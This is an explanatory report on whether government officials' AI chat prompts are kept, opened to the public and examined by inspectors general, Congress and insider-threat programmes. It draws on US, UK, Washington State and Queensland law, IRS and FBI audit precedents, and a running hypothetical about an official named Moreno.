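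The order remains in force while the government appeals. NPR's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026) describes the dispute as of 16 October, when the appeals court heard arguments. The administration says that keeping every record is a burden and could stop advisers from speaking frankly. John Bellinger, who advised the National Security Council under George W. Bush, said that later presidents need the papers because they are often the only account of what a foreign leader told a predecessor. Michael Edney, a conservative lawyer who also worked for Bush, thinks Congress could probably require that records be preserved, but sees constitutional problems in giving Congress automatic access to them.

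Edney treats keeping a record and opening it as separate powers, a distinction that is useful for AI logs. The fear that advisers will stop speaking frankly is mostly about who will read the record and when, so it is a stronger reason to delay the record's release than to destroy it.

Several judges pressed the administration's lawyer hard to say where the president's power over official papers would end, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim*. The court doesn't appear to have ruled as of early December 2026, and the case may go to the Supreme Court.

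Raskin and Garcia asked for a private briefing by 11 November on the White House's retention policies, contracts with AI companies and controls on access. In the only reported response to their letter, a White House official told Politico that the administration preserves all the records the law requires. It is unclear from that statement whether the administration counts AI chats among those records. Later in November, Raskin sent agencies wider requests to preserve records before his party takes control of Congress. The White House replied that it follows federal retention rules and disputed the authority behind the requests, according to News Made Clear's *Democrats ask Trump agencies to preserve records as White House disputes demands* (2026).

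Even if the chats survive as presidential records, the public can't request them under freedom-of-information law while the president is in office. People can generally request them starting five years after the president leaves, and a president can restrict some categories for up to twelve years.

### Places where prompts count as records

Washington State defines public records more broadly than federal law does. Its definition covers material that an agency made or received in connection with public business, without the federal requirement that the material be worth preserving. Washington State Archives' *Are Generative AI Interactions Public Records?* (2024) tells state and local agencies that any AI exchange relating to public business is a public record, even if it takes place on an employee's personal account.

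How long agencies must keep an exchange depends on what it was about and why it took place, according to the state archives' *How Long Do Generative AI Records Need to Be Kept?* (2024). Agencies can treat an exchange as transitory if an official was only trying out ideas, but must keep one that helped to develop an ordinance for as long as other records of that work. The archives warn against keeping everything, which they call "a strategy for chaos".

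In 2015, a state appeals court held in *Belenski v. Jefferson County* that automatic logs of county employees' internet use were public records. *Open the Pod Bay Doors*, an article by MRSC, a nonprofit that advises the state's local governments, extends the reasoning to saved prompts. It concludes that agencies can probably delete most prompts, like browser histories, as soon as they no longer need them. But an agency must produce any prompt that still exists when somebody requests it, even if its retention period has ended.

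Washington State therefore doesn't guarantee that a prompt will last longer than it would in a federal agency, but it gives the public a claim to the prompt while it exists, even if no official has used it yet. Cities can make that claim easier to meet, as Seattle does by requiring every AI product it approves to be able to export all prompts and responses.

In 2025, Nate Sanford, a reporter for the public broadcasters Cascade PBS and KNKX, used Washington state's public records law to obtain thousands of pages of ChatGPT logs from the cities of Everett and Bellingham. Staff had used the chatbot to help write emails to residents, social media posts and policy documents. The logs let residents see which official messages began as AI drafts, which they couldn't tell from the finished messages.

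The United Kingdom's Freedom of Information Act instead applies to information that a public authority holds, whether or not anybody has classed it as a record. In March 2025, *New Scientist* used the Act to obtain some of the ChatGPT exchanges of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. Kyle had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on, and what terms such as "quantum" meant. His department refused the first request because his ChatGPT history mixed personal and official use, but agreed to a narrower request for the official exchanges. Giving officials separate work accounts would make it much easier to separate official exchanges from personal ones.

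In Australia, the Queensland Government's *Artificial Intelligence and public records* tells state agencies to document their interactions with AI comprehensively. Agencies must manage prompts, responses and processing steps as public records. The state's chatbot, QChat, keeps records for three months and disposes of them after six, so staff have to copy anything important into a proper filing system. As in US federal agencies, a record's survival may depend on an official recognising its value before the system deletes it.

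### What agencies can withhold

A requester may receive a log with much of the text blacked out. Unlike the Federal Records Act, the US Freedom of Information Act applies to documents that a federal agency created or obtained and controlled at the time of the request. A prompt that the agency has classed as a non-record under the Federal Records Act could therefore still be open to a request if the agency hasn't deleted it.

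The exemption most likely to affect prompts covers internal discussion before a decision. It lets staff test ideas without having every draft made public, and many prompts are drafts of this kind. The agency must still release facts that it can reasonably separate from opinions, and it can withhold the rest only if it expects release to cause some harm. Because the exemption is meant to protect frank discussion among officials, it applies less clearly to a chatbot's response than to a colleague's advice. But a response often repeats the prompt, so releasing the response can reveal the prompt.

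Other exemptions protect personal privacy, classified information and business secrets. The agency could remove Moreno's name from the exchange about the March figures, although the director would still recognise the question. Withholding the question would protect Moreno better, but the public would then learn nothing about the order.

Washington has a similar exemption for preliminary drafts and recommendations, which stops applying when an agency publicly cites the document in connection with an action. British departments can withhold material about developing policy, but they must weigh the public interest in releasing it. They can also withhold personal data about staff and members of the public.

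The federal exemption for law-enforcement files could apply to an employee's captured log if the investigation concerned a possible breach of the law. The agency could then withhold the log if releasing it would interfere with the case or unjustifiably invade someone's privacy. In the National Archives' second scenario, the agency must keep the log because of the investigation, and it could refuse a request for the log for the same reason.

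## Can inspectors general and legislatures use the logs?

Inspectors general (IGs) have a strong legal right to the AI logs of their own agencies, including prompts that the agency doesn't treat as federal records. Congress and its auditor, GAO, have weaker rights. All three face practical problems that are harder than the legal ones. A log may no longer exist by the time someone requests it, and the president can remove an IG for requesting one.

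### What an inspector general can demand

The Inspector General Act of 1978 gives each IG access to "all records, reports, audits, reviews, documents, papers, recommendations, or other material" about the agency's work. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, quotes this wording in its article *Watchdog Barks for Access to FBI Records*. "Other material" includes more than federal records, so if Moreno's agency decided that the question about the March figures was not a record, the IG could still demand it unless the agency had already deleted it.

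Agencies have disputed the scope of this clause. In 2010, the Justice Department and others began vetting and redacting sensitive documents before giving them to IGs, which slowed the IGs down, according to POGO. The FBI cited laws that keep grand jury testimony, wiretaps and credit reports secret. In July 2015, the Office of Legal Counsel partly agreed with the FBI. Its opinion, Justice Department (2015), allowed the department's IG to see such material for many reviews of how the department conducts investigations, but not for every purpose. The office reasoned that a right to "all records" was too general to override a secrecy law. The department could therefore decide whether an IG's purpose qualified before handing over the protected material.

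Michael Horowitz, the department's IG at the time, took the dispute to Congress. Testifying for IGs across the government, Horowitz (2015) asked for a law affirming that an IG can independently obtain anything the agency has that the IG considers necessary. Congress had already barred the department from spending money to deny its IG timely access, but the FBI kept contesting the point. For 2016, Congress added that only a law that expressly mentions the IG could limit access. The Office of Legal Counsel (2016) accepted that this wording overrode the secrecy laws while the spending law was in force.

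The Inspector General Empowerment Act of 2016 made the rule permanent and extended it to the rest of the government. IGs must now get timely access to all materials available to the agency, whatever other laws provide, unless Congress has passed a law that names the IG and limits that access. This should defeat most objections an agency might raise to handing over AI logs, because general privacy rules, the sensitivity of unfinished advice and confidentiality clauses in vendor contracts don't fall under that exception.

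In the same act, Congress exempted IGs from the Privacy Act's procedures for computer matching, in which software compares two sets of records about people. An IG can therefore compare an AI log with travel claims or personnel files without first negotiating a formal agreement. IGs at three agencies could also compare their agencies' logs to find the twelve analysts who asked about the same order.

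An inspector general's right of access normally extends only to their own agency, which is a problem on a shared platform. FHFA's inspector general can demand whatever FHFA can obtain from USAi, and GSA's can examine the staff who run the platform, but neither can demand a third agency's prompts.

An agency that resists also faces little immediate penalty. An IG can't sue the agency for its records and can only report the refusal to the agency's head and Congress. The heads of a few departments, including Defense, Justice and Treasury, can stop some inquiries to protect matters such as national security, though they must tell Congress. Delaying is easier than refusing, and an agency might insist that its lawyers read every prompt first. If the system deletes prompts after 30 days, a five-week delay could have the same effect as a refusal unless the IG had already made the agency save a copy.

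### What Congress and GAO can obtain

A congressional committee can subpoena an agency's logs, but an individual member can only request them. The House Democrats who wrote to President Trump about Grok in October 2026 were in the minority, so their letter was a request. They will be able to issue subpoenas once their party controls the committees in January 2027.

A subpoena doesn't guarantee that Congress will get the documents. The president can claim executive privilege, which protects confidential advice within the executive branch, and a lawsuit to overcome the claim can take years. The Justice Department decides whether to prosecute an official who defies Congress, and it usually doesn't if the official acted on the president's instructions. Committees often settle for a summary or a private viewing. A summary of an AI log would let the agency choose which prompts were important enough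 to include.

GAO has a statutory right to agency records and can sue if an agency refuses to provide them. But it cannot sue if the president or the director of OMB certifies both that freedom-of-information law would let the agency withhold the record as internal deliberation or a law-enforcement file, and that disclosure would substantially impair the government's operations. Many prompts could easily meet the first condition. The White House could therefore keep GAO from seeing a log that the agency's own IG has a right to read.

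Members of Congress can also ask an IG to look into a matter for them. In February 2023, after a leak of confidential tax information, the chairman of the House Ways and Means Committee asked the tax agency's inspector general how it investigates unauthorised access. The IG's office briefed the committee and wrote two memorandums, the second of which is Verneuille (2024), *Access to and Safeguarding Federal Tax Information*. The committee could learn how the logs work without having to search the records of named employees and taxpayers itself.

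### Audits of who opens tax files

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), has one of the most developed systems for auditing what officials look up. It is part of the Treasury Department but operates independently and has its own mandate, according to TIGTA's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026). It looks for misconduct that the Government Accountability Office (GAO) describes as the wilful unauthorised access, attempted access or inspection of tax information.

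IRS systems record which employee opened which taxpayer's file and when, and they are supposed to send these audit trails to a central repository. Investigators look for files that an employee had no evident reason to open, such as the return of a neighbour or a former spouse. They compare the log entry with the employee's assigned work, then interview people. The logs need to contain only metadata, because the offence is opening a file without a work reason.

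GAO has counted about 1,700 completed investigations of suspected unauthorised access between 2012 and 2021. About 27% found a violation, and most of the employees concerned were suspended, resigned or lost their jobs. Even where the rule is clear and the log shows exactly which file an employee opened, most suspicions didn't lead to a finding against the employee. Suspicions based on the text of an AI prompt, which might be a joke or a hypothetical question, would probably be confirmed less often.

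These figures show that audit trails help detect misuse, but not how much they deter it. An average of around 46 confirmed violations a year, in a workforce of tens of thousands, could mean that staff rarely snoop because they expect to be caught, or that investigators miss most of the snooping. The leak that prompted the committee's request is evidence against complete deterrence. An IRS contractor stole the returns, and newspapers published stories based on them well before prosecutors charged the contractor.

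Audits also depend on every system sending its records to the repository. The IRS moved its asset-management system to a cloud platform in November 2024, but TIGTA found that the system's audit trails never reached the repository, MeriTalk reported. The staff who ran the repository told TIGTA they didn't know the system existed. An agency that adopts a new AI assistant every few months could easily make the same mistake.

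A second weakness is that agencies may not adequately monitor administrators. TIGTA's *The IRS Needs to Address Access Control Deficiencies* (2026) examines access to a large data platform where the IRS stores taxpayers' account and case data. According to FedScoop, the IRS requires its administrators to work through a tool that records everything they do with elevated privileges, but hadn't adequately monitored those accounts. Administrators can often see and change more than ordinary users, so an audit that covers only ordinary users leaves out some of the people best able to misuse the system.

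TIGTA has to do this work with its existing staff, who completed 900 investigations of all kinds between April and September 2025, according to its *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025). The IRS lost a quarter of its workforce over roughly the same period, presumably including some of the people who knew how its logs worked.

### Reviews of the FBI's searches for Americans

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without an individual warrant, including messages Americans send them. When FBI staff search the collected messages for an American's name, email address or phone number, the government calls the search a US-person query, and each query is logged.

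FBI staff who search the programme's surveillance data for an American must record why, because the search may be legitimate and metadata alone doesn't show reviewers the reason. Justice Department lawyers check samples of queries against the rules and report violations to the court that supervises the programme. The FBI refers possible intentional misconduct to its own Inspection Division, and Congress receives an annual account. Such reviews have found improper searches for protesters, political donors and a member of Congress.

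The yearly totals have fallen sharply. Newsday (2025) reported the figures for 2023 and 2024, and the government has since published the total for 2025. The latest report in the official series is the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from ODNI, the office that coordinates US intelligence agencies.

| Year | FBI queries about US persons | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 | |
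| 2023 | 57,094 | down 52% |
| 2024 | 5,518 | down 90% |
| 2025 | 7,413 | up 34% |

The rules changed at the same time. From 2021, the FBI altered its search software so that staff had to choose to include Section 702 data, instead of searching it by default. It also required written justifications and a lawyer's approval for large batches of queries. In April 2024, Congress required a supervisor or lawyer to approve nearly every US-person query in advance. The FBI's internal auditors found that about 82% of sampled queries followed the rules before the first set of changes, and about 96% did afterwards.

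ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, credits "strengthened policy controls and reforms" for the lower totals. That seems right, but it makes the case weak evidence that logging deters people. Changing a default setting removes searches that nobody meant to run, and requiring approval stops some searches and makes others not worth the effort. Staff who expected an audit may also have held back, but the totals don't show how much of the drop this explains. The improvement from 82% to 96% is better evidence of good conduct because it measures the share of queries that followed the rules, though it reflects training and new software as well as the reviews.

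The court and Congress knew how many searches were improper only because the searches were logged and reviewers sampled them. Without that knowledge, there would have been much less pressure for the rule changes, which probably produced most of the deterrence.

The log also had a gap. In 2024, Justice Department reviewers learned of a filter that FBI staff could use to pick out one person's messages from those of a foreign target. The FBI hadn't treated use of the filter as a query, so the safeguards and the counts didn't apply to it. The totals in the table therefore leave out any searches that the FBI didn't define as queries. An AI log could have the same problem if an agency counted what staff typed into a chat window but not what an AI agent searched for them.

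Neither precedent applies easily to Moreno's case. Auditors of tax files and FBI queries can recognise an improper search because staff may look people up only for specific purposes, but very few AI prompts are improper in themselves. Moreno's question was reasonable, and the possible misconduct was the director's order, which was given without using the assistant. The two precedents would be a much better model for auditing the people who search the AI log. If the director looked up Moreno's prompts, an auditor could ask why, just as TIGTA asks an IRS employee why they looked up a neighbour's tax return.

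### What inspectors general have published on staff use of AI

The most detailed recent work comes from the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large hospital system. In October 2025, the inspector general's office began reviewing two chat tools that the department lets staff use with patients' health information. In January 2026, before finishing the review, the office warned that the hospital system had no formal process for reporting, tracking and responding to safety problems with generative AI. Without one, the department couldn't detect patterns in the tools' mistakes.

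The full report followed in June. VA OIG (2026) found that the department gives clinical staff general training but doesn't centrally curate or evaluate their prompts. To see how staff used the tools, the inspectors examined 135 prompts from an internal prompt-sharing application, according to The HIPAA Journal's *VA OIG Identifies Lack of Oversight of VA GenAI Chat Tools*. Staff had chosen to share these prompts, so they weren't a log of what everyone typed. A doctor would be less likely to share a prompt that led to a wrong dose in a patient's notes than one that worked well.

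The scale of use is also uncertain. The HIPAA Journal reports that more than 15,000 staff were using the tools. The IG's report gives 10,997 active users of one online discussion channel about AI and 4,835 of another, which add up to 15,832. If the HIPAA Journal's figure comes from that sum, it counts people who used the channels, not the tools, and may count some of them twice. A metadata log would have made it possible to count the tools' users in minutes.

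The VA's inspectors had a right to the logs under the 2016 act, but they were asking whether the department had safeguards, and they could answer much of that from a sample of shared prompts and some interviews. Reading the real prompts would also have meant going through patients' medical details. Still, the review gives no example of an inspector general using a content log to reconstruct how officials used AI.

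TIGTA has recommended that the IRS use another kind of log, its network traffic logs, to identify visits to outside AI sites, and that it restrict further access to those sites so that staff don't inadvertently reveal sensitive information. This would help protect taxpayers. But it also means a watchdog is asking managers to watch their staff more closely, and blocking the sites would remove a place where an official might ask a question out of the agency's sight.

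The Illinois Office of Executive Inspector General (2026) concluded that a state employee had mishandled confidential information when using AI. The agency dismissed the employee and introduced further compliance measures. The published work so far deals with safeguards and mistakes by ordinary staff. No IG has yet published a case in which AI logs exposed an abuse of power by a senior official, although such a case might well stay confidential for some time.

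### When the log has expired or makes no sense

Serious inquiries often last much longer than the text of a prompt is kept. The Labor Department OIG opened its case concerning Lori Chavez-DeRemer, the former labor secretary, on 6 January 2026 and issued its *Report of Investigation* (2026) on 3 September, 240 days later. GAO's audit of the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces labour law, took a year. USAi's raw prompts would have expired early in either inquiry.

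An IG can avoid part of this problem by demanding a copy on the first day of the inquiry. The worst losses come before anyone complains, and later, when the inquiry reaches people nobody suspected at the start. The Labor Department's investigators looked into several additional allegations, including misuse of government resources. If an inquiry into Moreno's director led to a deputy secretary after four months, the IG would have no raw text from the period that mattered unless the first demand had also covered the deputy secretary's office.

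Even a complete log can be hard for an outsider to use. Moreno's entry records "default instructions, version 12", which a reader can't interpret without the text of version 12. A reader might also need to know which accounts belonged to software, what each administrator could do at the time, and whether a blank field meant that nothing happened or that the system didn't record it. The people who know usually work for the agency, and sometimes for the official under investigation. An IG's power to demand documents doesn't extend to making the agency write down what it never recorded.

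GAO found incomplete records of access requests at the National Labor Relations Board. In April 2025, the Board took on two temporary staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting initiative. GAO's *National Labor Relations Board Detailees Did Not Access IT Systems* (2026) reports that they requested access to seven personnel systems and the Board approved access to two. For three of the others, the Board had no document specifying the access requested, because the requests were oral.

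The Board deleted the pair's accounts on the two systems in August 2025, before GAO asked to see them, so GAO couldn't verify what the accounts had allowed them to do. The Board said one of the accounts could purge documents from personnel files. GAO still had the sign-in logs for the main accounts, through which users reach all the other systems. Those logs showed no sign-ins between 16 April and 25 July 2025, which fits the Board's statement that neither person ever collected a laptop.

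A Wired story, reposted in beSpacific's *Federal Investigators Say Certain DOGE Records Were Deleted* (2026), said the deletion eliminated the records of what DOGE staff accessed and when. GAO didn't go that far. It reported that the Board had deleted accounts, and it had other logs it could use to check for sign-ins. The deletion removed evidence of what the two people could have done, which would have mattered a great deal if the logs had shown that they signed in.

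### The whistleblower's account

GAO chose its dates to avoid a more serious allegation. Daniel Berulis, who worked on the Board's computer systems, told Congress in April 2025 that DOGE staff had arrived in March, obtained broad access to case files and may have let data leave the agency. He also said that records that should have shown their activity were missing. The Board denied that DOGE had access to its systems at that time and said its own inquiry had found no breach. HPPR's *Labor watchdog opens investigation into DOGE whistleblower claims after NPR reporting* (2025) reported that the Board's inspector general then opened an investigation.

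GAO's finding supports the Board for the period after 16 April, but doesn't cover Berulis's claims about March. The Board's inspector general was still investigating in July 2026, more than a year after opening the case.

If Berulis is right, the missing log is evidence that somebody hid something, but if the Board is right, there was nothing to record or the gap has an ordinary explanation, such as a system that never kept the log. An inspector who has only the agency's logs can't easily tell which explanation is correct. A second copy outside the agency's control would help, as would a record of which logs the agency was supposed to be keeping on a given date.

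### Inspectors general since January 2025

An IG's right to the logs is less useful if the IG can lose their job for asking for them. On 24 January 2025, President Trump removed more than a dozen IGs in a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. CBS News puts the number at 17. The law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, but Trump gave neither.

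The agencies removed the IGs by cutting off their access to devices, networks and buildings. So an agency that runs its own log can shut out the person auditing it within minutes. Thirty days' notice would at least give an IG time to save a copy of the log and pass the work to a deputy.

Eight of the IGs sued. Justice Department lawyers argued that the president can remove an IG "at any time and with no preconditions", according to *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general*, an Associated Press report carried by AM 920 The Answer. Judge Ana Reyes disagreed in September 2025, writing that it was "obvious" that President Trump had violated the Inspector General Act. But she refused to reinstate the IGs, because the president could give notice and remove them again 30 days later.

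Reyes paused the rest of the case until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, about the removal of a Federal Trade Commission member. In June 2026, the Court ruled that the president can fire the heads of independent agencies without cause (Newhouse, 2026, *President can fire independent agency heads without cause, Supreme Court rules*). The ruling probably also weakens the Office of Special Counsel, where Moreno would complain about retaliation.

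Its effect on IGs is less certain. The Inspector General Act requires the president to give notice and an explanation for removing an IG, which is a lighter burden than proving cause. *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter* (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth, 2026) also reports that the first district judge to consider the question upheld protections for lower-ranking officers. In July 2026, Reyes told the two sides to prepare for a ruling on the remaining claims, which include back pay. If the IGs win, they could receive money and a declaration that their removal was unlawful, but they are unlikely to get their jobs back.

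The administration has also used funding against IGs. The Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency trains and supports IG offices and investigates complaints against IGs. OMB told the council that it would receive no funds for the year starting in October 2025. A legal complaint from CREW (2025), an ethics watchdog, puts the amount withheld at about $28 million and quotes OMB's description of IGs as "corrupt, partisan". Two senior Republican senators, Collins and Grassley, asked OMB to reverse the decision. OMB then released nearly $4.3 million to keep the council running until 30 January 2026, according to Nextgov's *Trump administration resumes funding for inspectors general hub after previously blocking it* (2025).

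House Republicans now want to abolish the council. Supporters of their bill cite a GAO finding that the council often missed requirements when investigating allegations against IGs, as Newhouse (2026) reported in *Inspector general group would be axed under new House GOP bill*. This is a fair criticism, since IGs with access to everyone's prompts need supervision too. But American Oversight, which opposes the bill, says in *Oversight Committee Advances Bill to Abolish CIGIE, a Loss for Accountability* (2026) that it would give the White House authority to oversee IGs. An amendment published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would have IGs post their reports on a shared website in the manner prescribed by the director of OMB, which also writes the rules on what agencies must log.

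Abolishing the council could make AI logs harder to use across agencies. IGs at different agencies would have to discover that they were looking at the same order, and the council is the obvious place for them to share findings. The average IG office in a Cabinet department has also shrunk by 19% since the end of 2024, and IGs are producing fewer reports, according to a Partnership for Public Service study that Newhouse (2026) covered in *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval*.

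IGs still criticise the government, however. The VA and the Labor Department both lost their IGs in January 2025, and both offices published critical reports in 2026. NPR's *4 things investigators learned about the dysfunction at Trump's Labor Department* (2026) notes that the Labor Department's office is led by Anthony D'Esposito, a former Republican congressman. His office nonetheless found that Trump's labor secretary, Lori Chavez-DeRemer, had broken the department's harassment policy. She had been out of office for more than four months by then, so the finding hurt the administration less than it might have.

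An IG who demanded the log behind an order the White House supported would be in a harder position than either of those offices was. Moreno's IG would have a legal right to the entry and could probably get it within days. But they could be removed before finishing the report, and a court might rule a year or two later that the removal was illegal.

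## How does insider-threat monitoring work, and what limits it?

US agencies that use classified networks must monitor what their staff do on them, to find people who might leak, steal or sabotage. The law does little to stop security staff from reading an official's AI prompts. It restricts more tightly what an agency may do to the official afterwards, but enforcement depends largely on bodies whose leaders the president can now dismiss.

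### The order and the minimum standards

In October 2011, President Barack Obama ordered agencies to set up insider-threat programmes, the year after a soldier, Chelsea Manning, gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of classified documents. Executive Order 13587, *Structural Reforms To Improve the Security of Classified Networks* (Federal Register, 2011), covers every agency that operates or uses a classified network. The White House's *National Insider Threat Policy and Minimum Standards* (2012) then set 26 detailed requirements, and the National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) explains how agencies can meet each one.

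Monitoring on classified networks, which the government calls user activity monitoring, goes well beyond an ordinary audit log. The software must be able to record keystrokes, take screenshots, copy files and capture the full content of emails and chats. It must also raise an alert when someone's activity matches a rule, which the task force calls a trigger.

On a monitored laptop, the software could record a question that Moreno typed into the AI assistant but deleted before sending. The assistant's own log would probably not contain that question. The software could also record what Moreno did with the assistant's answers. USAi's 30-day limit wouldn't apply to the software's screenshots, so they could preserve evidence about the director's order after the AI platform had deleted its own records. The inspector general could demand the screenshots.

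The minimum standards require this monitoring only on classified networks. A separate directive extends it to unclassified systems that hold information about weapons or military operations, and some agencies have chosen to monitor their other unclassified networks too. A statistics office like Moreno's would probably not have to monitor its unclassified networks, but it could. Everyone with a security clearance must sign an agreement that the agency can monitor their activity on any agency network and use it against them.

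Obama's order forbids the programmes to "deter, detect, or mitigate" disclosures that whistleblower laws protect. But the order states that it creates no right anyone can enforce in court, so an employee whose agency ignored the ban would have to rely on another law.

### From an alert to a referral

A programme's staff usually work in a central office, or hub, which collects much more than computer activity. The National Insider Threat Task Force lists personnel records that analysts may find useful, including performance reviews, disciplinary files, mental health records and equal opportunity complaints. These records can provide an innocent explanation for an odd alert. But employees have a legal right to file discrimination complaints, and an analyst could easily mistake a complaint for a sign of resentment.

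The programme writes its own triggers, ideally with a lawyer's review. The task force advises agencies to classify the monitoring plan and keep its details even from the IT department, whose staff have broad access to systems and need monitoring too. This secrecy makes sense for catching spies, who could avoid triggers they knew about, but it also means that hardly anyone outside the programme can check whether a trigger is designed to detect theft or criticism.

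Suppose the agency has a trigger that raises an alert when an unpublished report leaves its usual folder, and Moreno's upload of the draft sets it off. An analyst first looks for an ordinary explanation, and could close the alert after seeing that the draft went only to the agency's approved assistant. If the analyst is still concerned, the programme can open a preliminary inquiry, using its own staff or trained investigators from another office.

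After the inquiry, the programme may refer the case to another office. Cases that may involve a foreign power go to the FBI, and lesser ones can go to the security office, human resources, the inspector general or a counselling service. The choice matters a great deal to Moreno, because the inspector general might investigate the order, while human resources might ask the director what Moreno was doing with the draft.

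The programme can also request files from the inspector general. Some agencies have appointed a senior official to decide what happens if the inspector general refuses. This arrangement is hard to reconcile with the inspector general's legal duty to protect complainants' identities, which an agency's internal procedure can't override.

The task force recommends some protections for staff. Response procedures must enforce whistleblower protections, and the programme must document each matter it handles. Several agencies also have supervisors, colleagues or outsiders review what the analysts look at. The task force presents this review as good practice, not a requirement, although it would be the closest equivalent to the audits of who opens tax files.

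### AI prompts as a security signal

A security team can capture prompts on the user's device or receive them from the AI service, as Treasury's security centre does with ChatGPT conversations. An agency can also buy software that scores prompts for risk.

Microsoft sells one such tool. The company's *Insider risk management policy templates* describes a ready-made policy called "Risky AI usage", which looks for visits to AI websites and sensitive information in exchanges with Copilot and AI agents. According to Microsoft (2025), it can also detect prompts with "risky intent". Microsoft has launched the feature in its clouds for US government and Defense Department customers, but that doesn't show which agencies have turned it on.

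Software can recognise a Social Security number fairly reliably, but judging intent is much harder. An official who attaches an unpublished report and asks whether an order is lawful might look like someone preparing a leak, but might equally be showing the caution an agency would want from its staff.

Analysts who review these alerts see a code instead of the user's name by default. In May 2026, Microsoft began letting them read the flagged prompts and responses while the name stays hidden, according to heise's *Microsoft Purview*. An analyst can therefore dismiss a harmless prompt without learning who wrote it. An authorised analyst can reveal the name after reading the prompt. Hiding the name wouldn't protect Moreno from a colleague who recognised the question.

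Microsoft also separates the people who set policies from those who investigate alerts, so administrators can't open the alerts their policies produce and investigators can't create policies. Administrators can loosen this separation by letting investigators adjust what sets off an alert.

Another of the company's templates is meant to detect data leaks by "risky users". It can start scoring an employee's activity after a poor performance review or a demotion, on the theory that people under stress at work are more likely to cause harm. In a government office, the employee may be worried about the same person who writes the review. If Moreno's agency used this template, the director could put Moreno under closer watch by giving a bad review, without asking the security team to do anything.

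### Why most alerts are false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts when the thing it detects is rare. For example, a hypothetical government might have 2,000,000 staff, of whom 200 are insider threats, and a detector that catches 90% of the threats and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

The detector flags 180 of the 200 real cases (200 × 0.90). It also flags 19,998 of the 1,999,800 other staff (1,999,800 × 0.01). Only 180 of the 20,178 people it flags are real cases, or about one in 112.

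Now suppose that analysts review every alert. They recognise 90% of the real cases and correctly dismiss 95% of the false ones.

| Stage | Real cases | Other staff | Share who are real cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole workforce | 200 | 1,999,800 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the detector | 180 | 19,998 | 0.9% |
| Still under suspicion after review | 162 | about 1,000 | 14% |

The review clears about 19,000 innocent people. But six out of seven people still under suspicion are innocent, and the two stages together miss 38 of the real cases. At half an hour per alert, the review would occupy between five and six analysts for a full year, and they would look into the activity of nearly 20,000 people who had done nothing wrong.

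The arithmetic assumes that the analysts don't repeat the detector's mistakes. If both rely on the same ambiguous prompt, the review will probably remove fewer false alerts. Analysts with other evidence, such as a travel record or an explanation from the employee, should do better.

This is also the best argument for collecting so many kinds of records in a hub. If other records narrowed the search to 20,000 staff who included 100 of the real threats, the same detector would flag 90 real cases and 199 other people. Almost a third of its alerts would be correct before anyone reviewed them. But the government would ignore the other 100 threats and watch the selected staff more closely. If the selection relied on complaints and bad reviews, many of those staff would be people in dispute with their managers.

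Agencies keep their triggers secret, so outsiders can't calculate the real error rates. The invented numbers still show that an alert can justify a closer look but is very weak evidence of wrongdoing.

### Searching a government office

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches, also applies when the government acts as an employer. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *O'Connor v. Ortega* (1987). Managers at a state hospital searched the office of a psychiatrist, Magno Ortega, while he was on leave during an investigation into his conduct. They took personal items, including a Valentine's card and a book of poetry, and later used them in a hearing.

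The justices agreed that public employees keep their Fourth Amendment rights at work, but no opinion won a majority. Four justices thought courts should decide case by case whether an employee could reasonably expect privacy. If the employee could, they thought the employer still needed no warrant, but had to have reasonable grounds for starting the search and could intrude no more than those grounds justified. Justice Antonin Scalia, who supplied the fifth vote for the outcome, would have allowed any work-related search that people would consider normal in a private company.

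In *Ontario v. Quon* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a police chief's review of officers' text messages. The city of Ontario, California, had given its police pagers with a monthly limit on text, and Sergeant Jeff Quon kept exceeding it. The chief obtained two months of messages to find out whether the limit was too low for police work. In one of those months, Quon sent or received 456 messages during working hours, of which at most 57 were about work, and some of the messages were sexually explicit.

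The Court assumed, without deciding, that Quon could expect some privacy, but held that the search was reasonable. The chief had a legitimate purpose and asked for only two months of messages, and the internal investigator removed the off-duty messages. The city didn't have to choose the least intrusive method.

An agency that pays for AI by use could easily be in the police chief's position. A high bill would be a legitimate reason to check whether an official's prompts were work-related, and reviewing a short sample of them would probably pass the test in *Quon*. A search of two years of prompts, or one begun because a manager disliked the official, would be harder to defend.

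A lieutenant had also told Quon informally that he didn't intend to read the messages as long as Quon paid the extra charges, even though the city's written policy allowed monitoring. The Court did not decide how much such an assurance counts. GSA's statement that USAi is not an employee surveillance tool might help an official in court, but it isn't reliable protection.

Login banners further weaken the official's position. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Food and Drug Administration’s Computer Monitoring of Certain Employees* (2014) explains that a broad enough banner can eliminate an employee's expectation of privacy. Clicking through the banner may also count as consent under the federal wiretap law, which otherwise requires a court order to intercept messages as people send them. The inspector general still advised agencies to check every search against the test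 in *O'Connor*, because courts don't always rely on the banner.

Neither Supreme Court case involved software that checks everyone's messages all the time. A standing trigger isn't based on suspicion of any particular person, so a court would have to decide whether a general need for security is a good enough reason to start monitoring. It probably is on a classified network. That is less certain for an ordinary office's chat assistant, but a court that accepted the banner might never have to decide this.

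### What the Privacy Act forbids agencies to record

The Privacy Act of 1974 bars agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, which include speech, religion and protest. An agency may keep such a record only if a statute expressly authorises it, the person agrees to it, or it is relevant to an authorised law-enforcement activity.

A content log can pick up such information by accident. If Moreno asked the assistant where to park near a protest on Saturday, the agency would have a record of political activity that it never wanted. The agency could argue that it was keeping a general log and not a file on Moreno's politics, but that argument would be much weaker if someone searched the log for "protest" and saved the results.

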